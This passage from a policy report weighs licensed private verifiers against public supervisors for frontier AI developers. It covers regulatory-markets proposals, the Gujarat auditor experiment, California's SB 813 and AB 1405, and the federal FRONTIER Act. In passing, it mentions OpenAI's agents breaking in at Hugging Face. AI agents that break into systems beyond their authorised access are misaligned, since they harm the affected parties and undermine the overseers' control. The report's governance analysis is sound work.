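Only the Commission has powers that clearly amount to supervision, and its uncertain authority over unreleased models seriously limits them. It will supervise in practice only if it can verify what companies tell it and is willing to issue orders when their answers are poor.

New York's office will be permanent and able to make rules, so it could develop into a supervisor, but it would probably need a new law before it could intervene in a release. The laws in California and Illinois require disclosure and penalize violations, and Illinois also requires a private inspection. The Federal Trade Commission's powers are mainly useful after a company has misled or harmed someone. The American and British testing bodies can learn more about a model than any of the state offices can, but they must rely on persuasion.

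The largest gap in governments' powers is over the training and internal use of new models. No EU, US federal or UK authority has clear legal power to stop either on the grounds that a model looks too dangerous.

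## Can private verifiers take the place of a public supervisor?

Private verifiers could do much of a public supervisor's inspection work, and might do some of it better. They could not replace the supervisor, because someone still has to check the verifiers and stop a developer that ignores them. The verifiers' honesty depends heavily on who chooses and pays them, and in most current proposals the developer does both.

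### How licensed verifiers would work

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose dividing the regulation of AI between governments and licensed private companies. Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a scheme could cover. It would work as follows:

1. The government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
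2. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve that result.
3. The law requires each AI company to hire a licensed regulator, but lets the company choose which one and switch later.
4. The private regulator sets technical requirements, monitors the company and may fine it.
5. The government audits the private regulators and can suspend or revoke their licences.

The private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency. They are not supposed to compete on strictness, since all must achieve the result the government has set. More recent proposals call such a body an independent verification organisation, or IVO.

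Some results are hard to measure. If the government wanted to stop models from helping terrorists make biological weapons, for example, Hadfield and Clark would have a panel of experts license companies that specialise in attacking a model's safeguards. The panel would judge whether a company's tests justified "high confidence" that the safeguards would hold, and could demand more of the tests as methods improved.

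*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system for developers. A government commission would license private bodies to write safety and security standards and audit each participating developer once a year. In return, certified developers would be protected from injury and damage claims when other people misused their models.

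The protection would not cover reckless or deceitful developers, or harm from a developer's own use of a model. OpenAI could still have faced claims over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, for example, because no customer was involved. Ball wrote the proposal while a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit organisation that promotes the IVO model to legislators.

### Why give the job to private companies?

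Existing rules often require an AI system to be "fair" or "robust" without specifying what test it has to pass. Governments have mostly left industry standards bodies to fill in the details. Hadfield and Clark object that this lets engineers, many of whom work for the companies concerned, settle political questions such as what counts as discrimination. They want elected governments to choose the goals and private regulators to find the best way to achieve them.

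Hadfield and Clark also expect the prospect of profit to attract engineers and investors to private regulation. For example, a private regulator of banks might build software that continuously checks how a bank's AI models treat customers. They doubt that a public agency would take the financial risks needed to develop such tools.

Ball adds that government agencies are slow to adopt new technology and that Congress may underfund them. He points to the agency that enforces US export controls on AI chips, which had old computer systems and too little money even though both parties supported its work. But he accepts that the American and British AI testing institutes have recruited capable staff.

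Another concern is that lawyers, doctors and other professionals whose work AI might replace could lobby a single regulator to restrict AI. Ball thinks that competition between private bodies would discourage needless rules, because a developer could move to a body with simpler rules. A trusted private body could also help developers share safety information without breaking competition law.

Private regulators could also work across borders. If Canada and Japan licensed the same one, a developer could satisfy both governments through a single set of inspections, and each government could still set its own goals.

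Several of these advantages are smaller at the frontier, where there are only about five developers. Hadfield and Clark suggest that a government might supervise five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. But at the frontier, the government could end up with as many organisations to supervise as before. Each verifier might also have just one large client, and would go out of business if that client left.

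Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three companies could not support a competitive market of regulators. Such a market therefore seems better suited to overseeing the thousands of businesses that use AI for tasks such as hiring or lending. *Both eyes open*, a 2023 paper that models regulatory markets mathematically, asks whether regulatory start-ups could avoid being bought by the AI companies.

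### What happens when clients choose their inspectors?

Weil argues that competition for clients will make verifiers lenient. A developer can look for the verifier most likely to approve its models, and a verifier that wants repeat business has good reason to approve them.

Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before 2008. Banks that turned mortgages into bonds paid the agencies to rate those bonds, and could go to a competitor if they expected a better rating. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

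Leniency was probably only part of the reason, because the agencies, like many banks, also relied on models that underestimated how far house prices could fall. Hadfield and Clark instead emphasise that the agencies were shielded from liability for their mistakes and had no formal government oversight. Licensed verifiers would have that oversight, but they would still have an incentive to please their clients.

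Supporters of private verification often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark appears on billions of products. Manufacturers pay UL to test their products, yet people trust the results. Weil explains that fire insurers backed UL at its start in 1894 because they lost money when faulty electrical equipment burned down buildings. UL had already earned its reputation by the time manufacturers were paying for its tests.

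Weil adds that a product's buyers are usually the people it might injure, so they want its maker to test it seriously. AI developers' customers have much less reason to care about harm to strangers, so UL's success is weak evidence that developers would pay for strict tests for that risk.

Car insurance is a closer comparison because it covers harm to strangers. American car insurers fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians, and they benefit from accurate ratings because they pay when their customers injure someone. Weil would use compulsory insurance to give AI verifiers a similar incentive, though no insurer could cover the largest disasters.

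### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when inspected firms no longer choose and pay their inspectors.

Gujarat required many industrial plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired a private auditor, who measured its pollution and reported the results to the state regulator. Researchers working with the regulator followed 473 plants for two years and randomly assigned about half of them to a new audit system.

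Under the new system, each plant was randomly assigned an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated some of the measurements soon afterwards. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate.

Auditors under the old system reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which suggests they knew what result their clients needed.

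Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant had met a pollution standard. The plants also polluted less, with the largest reductions at those that had polluted most.

This experiment is the best evidence for Weil's view that developers should not choose their own verifiers. It is also good evidence that private inspectors can be honest, because the auditors in the new system were still private. But the researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show exactly how much each change mattered.

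A pollution reading is also much easier to check than a judgement about an AI model. A second engineer can measure the same chimney, but two competent teams might disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The method would work best for questions with clear answers, such as whether a developer ran the tests it had promised or whether a known attack still defeats its safeguards.

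Gujarat's regulator could also punish plants that broke the rules, and the plants probably cut their pollution because they expected the regulator to act on honest reports. The results therefore support combining private inspection with a public authority, not replacing one with the other.

The common fund that Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed for evaluators could work in the same way if officials also assigned the verifiers. Assigning them would remove the competition for clients that Hadfield and Clark rely on to reduce costs and encourage better methods. Officials could restore some competition by giving more work to the verifiers whose findings proved most accurate when other teams repeated their tests.

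### Would the threat of losing a licence be enough?

Supporters of licensed verifiers reply to Weil that the government could revoke the licence of any verifier that was too lenient. In Ball's proposal, every developer that the verifier had certified would then lose its protection from lawsuits. A careful developer would therefore have a reason to avoid a lenient verifier. Hadfield and Clark add that verifiers would have an incentive to expose competitors that cheated.

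The threat of losing its licence deters a verifier from leniency only if the government is likely enough to notice. Suppose a verifier finds a serious weakness at a client worth $50 million in future fees. If it reports the weakness, there is a 30 per cent chance that the client leaves, so the expected loss is $15 million. If it ignores the weakness, there is a 2 per cent chance that the government finds out and revokes its licence, which is worth $300 million, so the expected loss is only $6 million.

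The verifier would be better off being honest if the chance of discovery were above 5 per cent. The government could achieve that by having another team repeat some of the tests, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Waiting for an accident to reveal dishonesty would be much less effective, especially for tail risks.

For example, a careful verifier might keep its client's yearly chance of a catastrophe to 1 per cent, while a careless one allowed 2 per cent. After ten years, the careful verifier would have about a 90 per cent chance of a clean record and the careless one about 82 per cent. A clean record would therefore be very weak evidence that a verifier was careful.

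Weil argues that a government with enough expertise to check verifiers would have much less need for them. This is partly right, but repeating a sample of tests takes fewer people than doing all of them. If verifiers needed 100 people to inspect five developers, 20 officials might be able to check a useful share of their work.

But governments may not pay for even that much. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing certify much of its own work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019. According to Hadfield and Clark, the agency's oversight was badly underfunded, and government inspectors had repeatedly warned before the crashes that it was inadequate.

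A government might also hesitate to revoke a verifier's licence. If one verifier had certified three of the five largest developers, revocation would remove protection from all three, including any that had done nothing wrong. Ball accepts that this is a blunt penalty and intends it only for serious misconduct. Smaller penalties, such as fines or a ban on taking new clients, would be easier to use against ordinary leniency.

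### Should certification protect developers from lawsuits?

Ball offers developers protection from lawsuits to persuade them to join. Weil objects that this would encourage them to do only what the certificate requires. Suppose a certified developer discovers that criminals could misuse its model in a new way, which could lead to $100 million in damages. The verifier's standards do not mention the problem, and fixing it would cost $30 million. Without protection from lawsuits, the developer would save $70 million by fixing it, but with full protection it would save nothing unless it feared losing customers or its certificate.

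Ball argues that AI is a basic technology like electricity or the telephone network. A victim of telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company, and he thinks AI developers should have similar protection from claims about their customers' crimes. He also says that lawsuits are a wasteful way to compensate victims, who receive only about half the money defendants pay, and he worries that judges and juries without technical knowledge would set the safety standards.

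The comparison with telephones is only partly convincing. An AI developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests and can monitor for suspicious use, and Ball himself lists such monitoring among the safeguards developers should provide. The threat of damages can therefore make an AI model safer in ways it could not make a telephone line safer.

Ball suggests weaker forms of protection from liability. Full protection might apply only to incidents that caused less than $500 million of damage. Alternatively, courts could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care but let victims prove otherwise. A presumption seems the better compromise, because a developer that knew about a danger and ignored it could still lose in court. But Ball warns that weaker protection would persuade fewer developers to join, which is a reason to make verification compulsory.

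### Recent bills and laws

California now has a law on IVOs. Weil wrote in July 2026 that the bill, SB 813, had failed, but the legislature passed it in late August. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which tracks the state's legislative record, shows that it became law on 9 September as Chapter 179.

Weil describes an earlier version of the bill that would have protected developers from injury claims if they met the standards of an accredited private body. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), an audit can now help reduce a company's liability, but the state does not require audits.

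Under SB 813, auditors can apply for official recognition as IVOs. A companion law, AB 1405, requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law to register with the state from 2029. Auditors may not check their own earlier work or take a job if a financial or business interest would likely affect their judgement. They also may not assign someone who was responsible for the same matter at the client within the past year. They must keep their reports for at least ten years.

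These protections are useful, but a developer can still choose and pay its auditor. The audits also cover the controls the developer needs to comply with state law, so it might pass by following a weak safety framework of its own.

Weil reports that Connecticut's new AI law sets up a pilot lasting several years, in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations. Certification can help a company in court. The pilot could provide evidence about whether certified companies behave better, but companies that seek certification may already be more careful. A fair test would need to compare similar companies or, better, assign some verifiers at random.

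The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July 2026. It would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) to audit their risk management and report to federal officials. According to Fathom (2026), the bill sets a general standard, "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", and lets competing verifiers develop their own tests. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved inadequate.

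Fathom supports private verification and the bill, but it wants the government to have more ways to make developers fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". A verifier may find a problem months before it becomes an emergency, and somebody needs the power to require a repair.

In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs endorsed parts of the bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company had never supported a federal requirement for outside assessments. OpenAI's support may make a law more likely, though a developer might also prefer choosing its own verifier to having an official assigned to it.

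In November, Trahan was rewriting the bill. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would require more incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement. Those audits could cover models that developers use only for their own research, over which governments currently have the least power. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might continue without him. The bill will expire in early January 2027 if Congress hasn't passed it, but Democrats will then control both chambers and could reintroduce it.

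### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic chose Accenture, a large consulting company, to provide its embedded evaluators. The two companies already had a partnership, announced in December 2025, to help businesses use Anthropic's model Claude. The partnership included training about 30,000 Accenture employees.

Accenture is large enough to provide a sizeable team and does not depend on Anthropic for most of its income. But a critical report could damage its partnership with Anthropic, which may be worth far more than the evaluation fee. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict of interest at Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other services. Congress responded by banning auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

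AB 1405 might prevent a similar conflict in California, since it bars auditors whose business interests would be likely to affect their judgement. However, it applies only to audits of compliance with state law, so it may not cover an evaluator who checks a company's voluntary promises. Evaluators have published an open letter on independence, which matters especially when they have no legal powers.

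The White House accord of September 2026, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, also relies on voluntary promises. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* reports that President Trump described it as an agreement to "self-police". According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could tell directors about problems that managers had hidden, but a company that broke the agreement would face no legal penalty.

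The table compares these arrangements with bank supervision.

| | Bank examiner | Auditor under California's new laws | Anthropic's embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Legal right to see records and question staff | Agreed with the client | Similar to an employee's, if the company allows it |
| Who chooses | The supervisory agency | The client | The company |
| Funding | Public funds or a compulsory charge | The client's fee | An arrangement with the company |
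| Publication | Most findings stay confidential, but formal orders are usually public | Must write a detailed report | Depends on the agreement |
| Power to stop an activity | The agency can issue binding orders | None | None unless the company grants it |

An embedded evaluator could eventually have better access than a bank examiner, particularly if it could watch a model during training. But a developer that disagreed with its evaluator could end the contract or ignore the advice.

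A guaranteed right to publish their findings would give evaluators some influence even if they had no legal powers. A developer would have a stronger reason to fix a danger if it knew that its evaluator could tell the public about it. The right should continue after the contract ends, because otherwise the developer could silence an evaluator by dismissing it.

An AI evaluator would have less reason for secrecy than a bank examiner if it left out details useful to attackers, so publishing its findings could partly make up for its lack of power. Publication would work better for a problem that alarms customers or investors than for one that threatens only people who have no dealings with the developer. It would be too slow if a developer intended to start a dangerous training run the next day.

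California may try to combine licensed verifiers with embedded ones. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to implement the new audit laws sooner, moving some deadlines up by about a year. According to Mondaq, his order also raises the possibility of placing IVOs inside frontier developers and creating a "kill switch" that the government could verify. If the state chose the verifiers and could act on their warnings, they would become part of public supervision.
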